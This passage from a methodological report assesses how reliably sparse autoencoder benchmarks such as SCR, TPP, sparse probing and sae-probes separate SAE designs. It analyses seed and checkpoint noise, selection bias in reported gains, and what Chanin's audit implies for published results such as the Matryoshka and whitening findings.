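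SCR also depends on the batch size used to train its classifiers, which has nothing to do with the SAE. On one set of tasks, with the damaged and perfect SAEs included, the top-10 correlation with GT-MCC was +0.72 at a batch size of 8, +0.79 at the default of 16, +0.70 at 32 and +0.54 at 64. Keeping the default avoids this problem. The choice of tasks matters about as much, since the average over three sets of tasks at the default batch size was only +0.64.

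The altered versions of the data give the most dramatic numbers. Chanin made the strengths of features more variable in one version, halved the firing probabilities in another, and multiplied them by 1.5 in the last. For each he trained five new SAEs and used a single set of tasks. These are the correlations with GT-MCC among trained SAEs only:

| Metric | Original data (35 SAEs) | More variable strengths | Half the firing rate | 1.5 times the firing rate |
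|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | +0.90 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| SCR top-10 | +0.65 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

Chanin argues that SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 is too large for the random choice of tasks to explain. But correlations based on five SAEs vary a lot. If the true correlation were always +0.65, five randomly chosen SAEs would give −0.10 or lower about one time in eight, so three attempts would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one such result. Sparse probing swings just as widely, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relationship between GT-MCC and L0 in that version of the data and doesn't count it against sparse probing, and SCR's weak results deserve the same caution.

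His most striking objection is that SCR top-10 ranks a "perfect" SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. He built this SAE directly from the true dictionary, so each latent has the exact direction of a feature and fires only and always when that feature is present. Both its ground-truth scores are 1, so a valid measure of overall quality should rank it first.

However, the perfect SAE contains only 4,096 of the 16,384 features. The top three levels of the trees take up 2,688 of its latents, which leaves room for 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the bottom level. An unwanted feature on the third level therefore usually has children that are missing from the SAE, and those children fire only when the unwanted feature does. If the artificial version of SCR adds the reconstruction error back, as SAEBench's does, the missing children remain in the activations after the unwanted latent is switched off,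 and the classifier can still use them to detect the unwanted feature.

Trained SAEs may not have this problem to the same degree. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that an SAE with too few latents has an incentive to mix several features into each one. If the latent for an unwanted feature has absorbed some of the directions of its missing child features, switching it off removes those too. Some trained SAEs might therefore be better at removing the unwanted signal even though their directions are less accurate. SCR would then measure removal correctly but still be a poor guide to how well an SAE has recovered the dictionary.

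Researchers could check this without training anything, by giving the perfect SAE all 16,384 features. If SCR then ranked it first, the missing features would explain the result. If trained SAEs still beat it, SCR would be rewarding something other than removing the unwanted feature, and researchers would have little reason to use SCR, even at top-10.

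## Improving a metric that separates too little

Sparse probing ranks SAEs fairly well on artificial data, but for real SAEs its scores vary too much between training runs to separate similar designs. Reducing that noise could make such a metric usable. It wouldn't fix SCR at top-500, where averaging would only give a more precise estimate of a wrong ranking.

Chanin suggests using more datasets, making the classifiers inside the metrics more reliable, and choosing latents in a way that works across training runs. Researchers can also keep the metric unchanged and average its scores over checkpoints or training seeds.

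### More datasets

The evidence that better datasets and classifiers help comes from comparing sparse probing with sae-probes. The seed share is the proportion of a score's variance on the Matryoshka panel due to the training seed.

| | Sparse probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35, from 5 datasets | 113, each with its own dataset |
| Training texts per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 |
| Test texts per task | 1,000 | 1,945 on average |
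| Latent activations | Averaged over all tokens | Last token only |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with a cross-validated penalty |
| SNR on the four-SAE panel | 2.8–4.2 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Seed share with 1, 2, 5 and 10 latents | 0.71, 0.57, 0.64, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.34, 0.09, 0.18 |
| Time per SAE on an H100 | 20–40 minutes | 5–15 minutes, with activations already saved |

With one latent, sae-probes has roughly four to nine times less reseed noise on three of Chanin's four public SAEs, but no less on the Llama SAE. The gain in SNR is smaller, and some of it may come from differences in sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved probing while dictionary size hardly mattered, and two of the four SAEs have twice the L0 of the other two. The seed shares are better evidence because every SAE in the Matryoshka panel has the same sparsity (k = 100).

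Chanin credits both the larger number of datasets and the cross-validated penalty, but the audit doesn't test them separately. The penalty is unlikely to be the main cause, because the difference in seed share is largest with one latent. In that case, the classifier is only a cut-off on that latent's activation. A penalty can shift the cut-off, but it can't discard a misleading latent when there is no other.

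The number of tasks may not be the main cause either. F compares the variance between designs with what seed noise alone would produce, and it is 10 for sae-probes with one latent. If seed noise were independent across tasks, cutting the 113 tasks to 35 would multiply its variance by 3.2 and lower F to about 4, and cutting them to five would lower F to about 1.4. These estimates are this report's own and assume that the designs differ equally on both sets of tasks. F for sparse probing is 0.2, so its 35 tasks may reduce noise little more than five independent tasks would. This could happen if a run that represents professions badly does badly on every biography task. New kinds of text would then help more than extra tasks from the same texts.

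Researchers could settle this by running each classifier on the other metric's tasks. For the final checkpoints of Chanin's twelve Matryoshka SAEs, this would take 24 evaluations and at most about 16 H100-hours, if none takes longer than sparse probing does now. They could also check by recalculating the sae-probes seed share from random subsets of its 113 datasets, which would take even less compute because it needs only the score on each dataset.

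SCR and TPP have more room to improve because each uses only two datasets. If noise is independent across datasets, using twenty instead of two would divide the noise's standard deviation by √10 ≈ 3.2. For TPP top-10, the smallest reliable difference between two single evaluations would fall from 0.039 to about 0.012, which is half the mean score. But TPP top-10 would still have almost no correlation with true quality on artificial data.

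### Checkpoints or training seeds

Averaging over checkpoints doesn't remove the luck of the training seed. If R is the variance between runs that no number of checkpoints would remove, and J is the variance between checkpoints within a run, then averaging m checkpoints from each of s runs leaves a noise variance of

(R + J/m) / s

Chanin calculated his seed share from averages over nine checkpoints, so it equals R + J/9. For sae-probes with one latent, the seed share is 0.08 and J is 0.65, which makes R about 0.008. A single checkpoint from a single run has a noise variance of 0.008 + 0.65 ≈ 0.66, and averaging nine checkpoints reduces it about eightfold, to 0.08.

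The table shows the results of this report's own calculation for five metrics. Each number is a share of that metric's total variance, so the numbers can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| Metric | One run, one checkpoint | One run, nine checkpoints | Three runs, one checkpoint each | Three runs, nine checkpoints each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
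| Autointerp | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

For sae-probes, scoring more checkpoints is clearly better than training more SAEs. Scoring eight more checkpoints takes 40 minutes to two hours, while training two more SAEs on 300 million tokens takes about six hours and removes less noise. For sparse probing, scoring eight more checkpoints takes three to five hours and removes less than a quarter of the noise variance, while training and scoring two more SAEs takes about seven hours and removes two thirds of it.

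More runs may still fail to separate the variants on sparse probing, because an F of 0.2 is no evidence of a real difference between them.

The calculation counts improvement during training as noise, which exaggerates the benefit of averaging checkpoints. When researchers compare SAEs at the same point in training, most of that improvement is shared and cancels out. If half of J for sae-probes were steady improvement, averaging nine checkpoints would reduce the noise by a factor of four to five instead of eight.

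Averaging over a whole run also favours designs that learn quickly, even if they end up no better. Averaging only the last few checkpoints is safer. But neighbouring checkpoints may share some of their noise, so averaging five of them may remove less of it than the formula predicts.

### Signal and noise in language-model benchmarks

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they choose training data. They often train small models on several datasets and compare benchmark scores, hoping that the dataset with the best scores will also be best for a large model. Heineman and colleagues studied which benchmarks are reliable enough for this, using 30 benchmarks and 465 language models.

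Signal here is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal divided by noise. For example, if 25 models score between 0.40 and 0.50 with a mean of 0.45, the signal is 0.10/0.45 ≈ 0.22. If a model's last few checkpoints have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.005, the noise is 0.005/0.45 ≈ 0.011, and the SNR is 20.

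These ratios are higher than Chanin's because he uses the standard deviation between models instead of the largest gap. For four evenly spaced SAEs, the largest gap is 2.3 times the standard deviation, so the ratio of 2 that he considers comfortable corresponds to about 4.6 here.

To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is useful, Heineman and colleagues measured decision accuracy, which is how often a benchmark ranks a pair of small models (60 million to 750 million parameters) in the same order as the corresponding pair with a billion parameters. They used models trained on 25 datasets. A benchmark's SNR on the small models explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks (R² = 0.626). Signal alone and noise alone both predicted decision accuracy poorly.

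They chose the largest gap from more than 20 measures of spread because it gave the highest correlation. Choosing it this way may slightly inflate the result, but the choice hardly matters, since R² in their comparison was 0.569 for the largest gap and 0.566 for the standard deviation, each divided by the mean.

They also tested how well trends fitted to small models predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model. Benchmarks with noisier scores at the end of that model's training had larger prediction errors, though the relationship was weaker (R² = 0.426).

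Measuring checkpoint noise requires no extra training runs. To test whether it can substitute for seed noise, the team trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of their data. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with both kinds of seed noise, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise therefore tend to have more seed noise, though the two may differ in size.

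### Three ways to raise the ratio

Heineman and colleagues then changed the benchmarks or the way they used them, and measured decision accuracy again:

| Change | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep 16 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 2.6 points higher |
| Keep 6 topics of AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model | 5 points higher |
| Average the last five checkpoints | 68.9% → 71.3% |
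| Score the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy | 77.0% → 83.7% |

The last two rows are for the average of all 30 benchmarks.

The team chose subjects and topics by ranking them by SNR and adding them one at a time, starting with the highest. They seem to have tested the selections on the same models they used to make them, so the gains may be smaller on new models. They suggest that a low SNR may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest SNR. This is weak evidence, because about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would fall in both groups by chance.

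A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its quality. AutoBencher had about 33,000 questions and the noisiest scores, while a random 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test, gave higher decision accuracy than the full MMLU. Adding questions improved most benchmarks up to about 1,000 questions, and some improved little after that.

Averaging checkpoints helped the combined score more than it helped individual benchmarks, most of which changed by less than a point. Heineman and colleagues say that decision accuracy improved on all except two benchmarks, but in their results it fell slightly on at least five when they averaged both the small and the large models' checkpoints. Averaging reduced the error in predicting the 13-billion-parameter model on 20 of 30 benchmarks.

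The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for length. A small model may solve almost no school maths problems, so its accuracy is close to zero whatever its training data, but it may still assign the right answers more probability than another small model does. The SNR rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of such problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Decision accuracy rose on 90% of benchmarks.

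### What carries over to SAEs

Checkpoint noise doesn't seem to be a good substitute for seed noise in SAE metrics, because the ratio between the two varies too much from metric to metric. On Chanin's Matryoshka panel, the standard deviation between runs is about a third of the standard deviation between checkpoints for sae-probes with one latent, but 1.7 times as large for sparse probing with one latent. Training progress inflates the checkpoint figures, but probably not by enough to explain this fivefold difference in the ratio. A likely reason is that a language model's benchmark score depends on the whole network, while these SAE scores can depend on whether one particular latent exists. SAE researchers therefore still need to train with several seeds.

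Averaging checkpoints should also work for metrics such as sae-probes, where most of the noise is within runs. But the calculation above shows only that averaging should reduce noise, and no result in the audit shows that this would help researchers choose better designs.

The audit does not test an equivalent of bits per byte for SAE metrics, even though many of them turn a continuous quantity into right or wrong answers. SCR and TPP could measure how much the classifier's probabilities change instead of how many texts it gets right. In autointerp, the judge could give a probability for each of the fourteen passages. Testing the change on sae-probes would require no new evaluations, because the metric already reports both accuracy and the chance that the classifier ranks a "yes" text above a "no" text. Researchers would only need to calculate the seed share for each measure.

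Keeping only the tasks with the highest SNR is riskier for SAEs because the panels are small. On a panel with four variants and three seeds, about six of the 113 sae-probes tasks would appear to separate the variants at the 5% level by chance. A task might also rank highly because its scores vary with sparsity. Anyone who tries this should choose the tasks on one panel and test them on another with matched L0.

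Decision accuracy would be a useful test, although a high score wouldn't establish that a metric is valid. Much of the material for the test already exists. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so researchers could check whether each metric ranks the designs the same way at the smallest and largest sizes. The differences between designs were clearer at larger sizes, which suggests that small SAEs may often give the wrong order.

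### Choosing the same latents in every run

A fixed list of latents halved autointerp's reseed noise on Chanin's main SAE. The list can't be used to compare SAEs from different runs, but it works within a single training run because latent 500 at one checkpoint usually develops from latent 500 at the previous one. It could therefore make autointerp scores easier to follow during training.

Pairing latents by the similarity of their directions would leave out latents that the runs don't share, which made up most of the dictionary in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs. The score would then exclude the parts where two designs differ most. It would probably also be too high, since Gerasimov and colleagues' SAE of frequently reappearing features scored higher than a standard SAE on autointerp.

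A more promising option is to hold the text constant instead of the latents. Researchers could choose 1,000 tokens once and, in every SAE, score the latent that fires most strongly on each token. The selection rule would be the same for every SAE even though the latents differ. It would favour latents that fire often, so researchers would need to sample rare words deliberately or report results separately for common and rare latents. The audit doesn't test this kind of rule.

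Sampling more latents is simpler. Chanin's $30 bill for autointerp covered 20 evaluations, or 40 if it included the runs with fixed latents, so each cost between $0.75 and $1.50. Scoring 4,000 latents instead of 1,000 would cost $3 to $6 per SAE. This would halve the reseed noise if errors are independent between latents, but it would not reduce variation between training runs.

### A procedure for one panel

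Suppose a team has enough compute for twelve training runs of 300 million tokens, the size of Chanin's Matryoshka panel. With four designs and three seeds each, two designs must differ by about 1.9 times the standard deviation between runs to pass a t-test at the 5% level. With two designs and six seeds each, the threshold falls to 1.3 times. A team with one new idea is therefore better off comparing it with a single baseline. The compute estimates below use Chanin's timings on an H100.

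1. **Choose the metric and the test before training.** On current evidence, sae-probes with five latents is the best choice for the main comparison. Other scores can be secondary.
2. **Score one existing SAE with five evaluation seeds.** This takes 25 to 75 minutes and gives the reseed noise.
3. **Train three runs of each design at the same L0.** This takes about 18 hours. Save at least five checkpoints near the end of each run.
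4. **Score the last five checkpoints of each run.** With sae-probes, this takes 2.5 to 7.5 hours. Use the scores to compare the variance between runs with the variance between checkpoints, but don't test for a winner yet. Testing now and again at the end would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%.
5. **Decide how to use the other six runs.** If the variance between runs is large, train three more seeds of each design. If it is small, train both designs at a second L0 instead, to see whether the result holds there. Either option takes another 18 hours, plus 2.5 to 7.5 hours for scoring.
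6. **Average the checkpoints of each run and compare the run averages.** Six runs of each design at one L0 would detect a true difference of 1.8 standard deviations about 80% of the time. If the team used two L0 values, it should report them separately, with the higher threshold of about 2.3 standard deviations for three runs of each design.

The whole procedure takes about 41 to 52 H100-hours, 36 of them for training. Adding RAVEL at the final checkpoint of every run would take another four to eight hours, and autointerp at all 60 checkpoints would cost $45 to $90.

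## What weak separation does to claims of progress

A research team with a noisy metric can report an improvement that is only luck, or discard a real one. The noise Chanin measured is high enough for both to happen often on some metrics. Either mistake does more harm when other teams build on the result.

### Choosing a winner by luck

Suppose a team trains ten variants of a design, scores each once on SCR top-500 and reports the best. If all ten are equally good, their scores differ only because of noise. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The reseed standard deviation on Chanin's main SAE is 0.022, so noise alone will typically put the best score 0.034 above the average of the ten, which is about a tenth of the metric's mean score.

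If a team scores ten equally good variants and an equally good baseline once each, the best-scoring variant will beat the baseline ten times out of eleven. A significance threshold only partly solves this, because it allows for one comparison and the team has made ten. If the team knew the standard deviation of the noise in each score exactly, the threshold would be 2.77 times that. A single variant would beat the baseline by more than the threshold 2.5% of the time, but the best of ten would do so about 14% of the time.

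The same bias appears when a team tries several learning rates, picks its best checkpoint, or computes SCR at seven values of top-N and reports the most favourable one. Random variation between training runs adds to this bias, so 0.034 probably underestimates it for ten separately trained SAEs.

Testing the winner again with a new evaluation seed removes much of the bias, because the new score played no part in the choice and so isn't inflated by luck in the first evaluation. It still includes any luck from the training seed, which the team can only remove by retraining the winning design with a new seed.

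### Missing a real improvement

Now suppose a new design really does raise the sparse probing score with one latent, by 0.005. The reseed standard deviation of that score is 0.009. The number of evaluations each SAE needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the noise and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Here n = 15.7 × (0.009/0.005)² ≈ 51. At 20 to 40 minutes each, 102 evaluations would take 34 to 68 hours on an H100, whereas training one of Chanin's Matryoshka variants takes about three. Even then, the team would only have shown that one trained SAE beats another.

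With one evaluation of each SAE, the better one would score higher 65% of the time, but its lead would pass the threshold only 6% of the time. A lead would have to be at least 0.025 to pass, which is five times the true gain. About one in seven significant results would favour the worse SAE. So if teams publish only significant differences, they will greatly overstate the gains and sometimes report the worse SAE as better.

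On sae-probes with one latent, one or two evaluations per SAE would be enough to detect a gain of 0.005. An improvement in an SAE may not raise both scores equally, but the difference in the number of evaluations needed is large enough that this hardly affects the choice of metric.

### Building on the last winner

Chanin describes SAE research as a series of small comparisons in which later work builds on whichever variant scored best. Small gains accumulate this way when the metric is reliable, but when it isn't, researchers put effort into changes that only look better.

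In a simple model, each team trains ten variants of the previous winner and adopts the one with the best sparse probing score. The variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.005 around the previous winner's, and reseed noise of 0.009 is the only source of error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.005² + 0.009²) ≈ 0.0103, and the best of ten appears to gain 1.54 × 0.0103 ≈ 0.016 on average. Only 24% of that gain is real, because true differences make up 24% of the variance in measured scores.

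| | One paper | Five papers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed gain | 0.016 | 0.079 |
| True gain | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| True gain if the metric had no noise | 0.008 | 0.038 |

The field would still make progress, but at half the possible speed, and the improvement reported in its papers would be four times the actual improvement. Researchers could reveal this overstatement by comparing the fifth winner directly with the original baseline on new seeds.

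The model also depends on a higher score meaning a better SAE. If the metric is invalid, the gains listed as true in the table could be losses.

### What remains of SAEBench's ranking

The best-known result from SAEBench is that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of its eight metrics, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues also report that they reconstruct activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The five metrics have very different standing after Chanin's audit:

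| Metric | Matryoshka's lead | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 30–40%, on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M | Chanin advises against it |
| TPP | Best of the seven designs | Chanin advises against it |
| Sparse probing | Best, but all scores are close together | Recommended, but weak at separating similar SAEs |
| RAVEL | Best of the seven designs | Recommended, but without a test against known features |
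| Absorption | 30–40% | Not audited |

The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seven designs were equally good and the eight metrics independent, some design would lead on at least five metrics only 1.6% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because sparse probing, SCR and TPP use the same professional biographies and Amazon reviews.

The individual leads are less certain. Seven designs, three dictionary sizes, six sparsity levels and two language models make 252 combinations, and the suite has just over 200 SAEs, so there is roughly one training run per combination. Only three of the six target sparsity levels (40, 80 and 160) fall in the range where Matryoshka does best, so at any one dictionary size its lead there comes from about three runs of each design. This is especially weak evidence for the sparse probing result, because the training seed strongly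 affects that score. ReLU SAEs do best on sparse probing above an L0 of 200.

Matryoshka's leads on SCR and absorption may also be the same finding, because rising absorption could explain why SCR falls during training for some other SAE designs. If so, Matryoshka's SCR lead is real, but it results from the lower absorption that SAEBench already measures. If something else causes the fall, the size of the lead may mostly reflect how long the SAEs were trained.

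Without SCR and TPP, there is still decent evidence that Matryoshka reduces absorption, some evidence that it separates related attributes better on RAVEL, and weak evidence on sparse probing. This supports a narrower claim than that Matryoshka is the best design for separating concepts. The finding that only Matryoshka gets better at separating concepts as dictionaries grow loses more support, because it rests mainly on SCR. On absorption, Matryoshka gets slightly worse with larger dictionaries, while the other designs get much worse.

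The evidence against the original ReLU design is stronger. That design comes last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, and three of those five remain. Karvonen and colleagues also cite Anthropic's earlier finding that most newer designs performed about equally well and all beat ReLU. Current metrics can probably detect a difference that large, even if they can't reliably rank the newer designs.

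### Why absorption needs its own audit

Absorption now carries much of the argument for Matryoshka, so its reliability matters more than it did before the audit. The metric tests whether an SAE has clean latents for the first letters of words:

1. Train a linear classifier for each letter on the language model's raw activations. Its weights give a direction for "starts with S".
2. Use sparse probing to find the SAE's main latent for that letter. Add further latents as long as each one improves the F1 score by more than 0.03.
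3. On new words, measure how much of the "starts with S" direction comes from the main latents and how much from others, such as a latent for "short".

If the main latents contribute 3 units on a word and the others contribute 1, the absorption score for that word is 1/4. The metric averages these scores over the words whose first letter the classifier gets right.

Step 2 depends on picking a single latent by sparse probing, which is sensitive to the training seed on other tasks. A latent whose improvement is close to 0.03 could count as a main latent in one evaluation and an absorbing one in the next. The metric also covers only spelling, and an SAE could have clean letter latents while its latents for professions or countries have many gaps. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues report for an RTX 3090, testing for seed sensitivity by scoring one SAE with five seeds would take about five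 hours, including setup.

Developers of new designs already compete to reduce absorption. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a training penalty against absorption and feature splitting, and say it avoids Matryoshka's loss of reconstruction quality. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in one text and 4 in another. The usual activity penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 whether one latent covers both texts or two latents cover one each. Jin and colleagues instead square each latent's activations, sum them across the batch and take the square root. The penalty is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 for one latent and 3 + 4 = 7 for two, so training favours keeping the concept in one latent. They apply the penalty only to latents with similar directions, because otherwise it would also merge unrelated concepts.

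The proof that the penalty works needs a condition that held for 88% of the absorption cases checked in trained SAEs. This supports the mechanism, but the evidence that the resulting SAEs are better depends on how well the absorption metric measures absorption outside spelling.

### A whitening result that survives without SCR and TPP

Whitening rotates and rescales a language model's activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without this step on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They list gains of 7.3% on sparse probing, 54% on SCR and 372% on TPP. The first figure comes from TopK SAEs and the other two from ReLU SAEs. These are the full averages:

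| Metric | ReLU, 12 pairs | TopK, 8 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| SCR top-20 | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| TPP top-20 | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |

Reseed noise is too small to explain the ReLU gains of 0.095 on SCR and 0.078 on TPP. With the noise Chanin measured at top-20, an average over 12 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.003 for SCR and 0.007 for TPP. The 372% relative gain on TPP overstates the improvement because TPP started close to zero.

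But neither score changed significantly on TopK SAEs, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the ordinary TopK ones on both. Sparsity might explain why whitening affected only the ReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps the same L0 when its activations are whitened, while the L0 of a ReLU SAE with a fixed penalty can change with the scale of its input. TPP in particular tends to rise with L0, and Sarawatula and Klindt don't report L0 for their ReLU SAEs. They suggest instead that fixing the number of active latents limits how much whitening can help. Comparing ReLU SAEs at matched L0 would show which explanation is right.

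The sparse probing result is much stronger. The gain is about 0.055 on both designs, including the one with fixed L0. In the eight TopK pairs alone, it is about 12 standard errors from zero if reseed noise is the only error. These pairs cover eight different configurations, so a single lucky training run can't explain the gain. The evidence for whitening is therefore good even without SCR or TPP, and the smallest of the three advertised percentages is the most reliable.

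### Pruning and the choice of layer

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, ask whether an SAE still works after someone shrinks the language model by setting half of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large the inputs to each weight are, and SparseGPT tries to minimise the change in each layer's output. These are averages over all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with the SAEs left unchanged:

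| Metric | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Gupte and colleagues say magnitude pruning does the most damage "without exception" across metrics and layers. But in their absorption averages, magnitude pruning does slightly better than both SparseGPT and no pruning. Explained variance still clearly shows that magnitude pruning is generally the most damaging method, so that conclusion doesn't depend on SCR or TPP.

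Averaging over 26 layers also makes TPP more informative than usual. If the noise is independent between layers and similar to that on Chanin's 16,000-latent SAE, the 0.020 gap between magnitude pruning and Wanda is nearly five standard errors. For a single layer, the smallest reliable difference on his main SAE is 0.039, almost as large as the average unpruned score, so the layer-by-layer TPP results provide very little information.

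Their second conclusion, that middle layers are the most vulnerable, depends more on the choice of metric. Under magnitude pruning, the three groups of layers lose these shares of their original scores:

| Metric | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| SCR top-10 | 34% | 57% | 18% |
| TPP top-10 | 31% | 79% | 83% |

The middle layers rank clearly last only on SCR. With Wanda and SparseGPT, however, explained variance falls most in the middle layers, so the conclusion has some independent support for those two methods.

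Using SCR this way is easier to defend than using it to compare SAE designs. Gupte and colleagues compare the same SAE before and after damage to the language model, and SCR top-10 responded strongly when Chanin damaged an SAE directly. But Gupte and colleagues chose top-10 partly because it gave "the clearest separation between pruning methods", which is likely to exaggerate the separation.

The paper appeared in August 2026, three months after Chanin's audit, and doesn't cite it. Ghosh and colleagues also reported SCR and TPP in October, alongside the other SAEBench scores. Both projects may have been well under way by May, and two papers are too few to show whether researchers are ignoring the advice. Counting the papers submitted in 2027 that use either score as their main evidence would be a better test.

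### Judging SAEs by useful tasks

Perhaps researchers should care much less about these scores. People train SAEs for tasks such as detecting harmful requests or steering a model's behaviour. If a simpler method does these tasks better than every SAE, it hardly matters which SAE has the best SCR score.

Chanin cites three studies from 2025 that support this view. Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression beat classifiers built on SAE latents when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that steering with SAEs worked less well than prompting or steering along the difference between average activations with and without a concept. A Google DeepMind team reported similar results on a safety-relevant detection task and said it was giving SAE research lower priority.

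Comparisons like these avoid much of the validity problem, because success at the task is what the user wants. They may also need less precision, since the gap between an SAE and a good baseline can be much larger than the gap between two SAEs. They are better evidence than any SAEBench score for choosing a detection or steering tool.

Comparisons with logistic regression are less helpful for someone trying to improve SAEs. If every SAE design performs worse than logistic regression, the result doesn't show which design to develop further. To show that, the tasks would have to separate SAE variants better than the proxies do.

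The sae-probes tasks began as a comparison with baselines. They make the best metric in the audit apart from the reconstruction scores, but even they separate similar variants poorly.

Unlearning has the most obvious practical purpose of the SAEBench metrics, but it seems to do worse. Karvonen and colleagues could use only one test set, because Gemma-2-2B contained too little knowledge of the subjects of the others, and Ghosh and colleagues found few significant differences on it. Chanin left AxBench out of his audit because it is a general test of steering, so his results can't show whether it would rank SAE designs consistently.

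Whether SAEs seem to be an improvement also depends on the baseline. They easily beat a classifier that uses only one position from the raw activations, but they usually lose to one that uses all of them. Comparing against the full classifier is right for someone who only wants to detect a concept, while the single-position comparison is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a single unit represents it. Selection on noise is a problem here too, because if a team tries a hundred SAEs and reports the best one against a single baseline, that SAE is more likely to win by chance than if the team had tried only one.

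Some uses of SAEs, such as discovering concepts, have no simple baseline. Logistic regression requires someone to name a concept and label examples, while an SAE can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. A useful test of discovery would hide a fact or behavior in a language model and see whether people find it sooner with one SAE than with another. Such a test would be slow and noisy, so researchers would probably still need proxies to decide which SAEs to test.

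Shi and colleagues propose grading claims about a feature by the evidence behind them. In their scheme, a successful classifier supports only a fairly weak claim, and showing that a feature explains behaviour requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. A good detection score, whether on a practical task or a proxy, therefore can't show that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

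### A precedent from disentangled representations

Machine learning researchers had a similar argument in the late 2010s over disentangled representations. They wanted networks to learn separate variables for properties such as an object's colour, shape and position, without labels. They proposed a series of methods and several scores for how well each method separated the properties.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models to compare the main methods. The random seed and hyperparameters often affected disentanglement scores more than the method did. The researchers also found no clear evidence that models with higher scores needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, so the scores were a doubtful guide to usefulness.

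Only some SAE scores fit this pattern. On Chanin's Matryoshka panel, the training seed mattered more than the variant for SCR top-10, but less for sae-probes with one latent. His four variants were also nearly identical designs, whereas Locatello and colleagues compared methods with different training objectives. It is therefore too early to conclude that SAE design generally matters less than the seed. Testing this would require training each of SAEBench's seven designs with several seeds at matched L0. Three seeds at one L0 would mean 21 runs, or about 63 H100-hours at the speed of Chanin's shorter runs.

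The earlier field also had the advantage of standard datasets made up of images with known properties, so researchers could check directly whether a model had separated those properties. For SAEs, this check is possible only on artificial activations or in narrow settings. Karvonen and colleagues mention earlier metrics for networks that play board games, where the state of the board supplies known features, but those metrics don't carry over to language models.

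### Other interpretability benchmarks

Researchers have run parts of Chanin's audit on other benchmarks. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how stable descriptions of latents are, and Klotz and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs for image models. Neither study combined repeated evaluation, repeated training and known answers.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. Half of it compares methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. The other half compares methods for locating a specific variable inside the model, and on that half SAE latents did no better than the model's raw activations. The benchmark can show this without being able to tell one SAE from another, so the result raises the same difficulty as the practical tasks.

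Chanin's checkpoint test doesn't transfer directly to circuit discovery. Many circuit-finding methods score each connection in a finished model without any training of their own, so they have no checkpoints across which quality should improve. The other tests have closer equivalents. Researchers could run each method on new samples of prompts to measure its noise, and on language models trained with different seeds to see whether the same method still ranks first. To test validity, they could build small networks with a known circuit and check whether the methods that recover it best also score highest.
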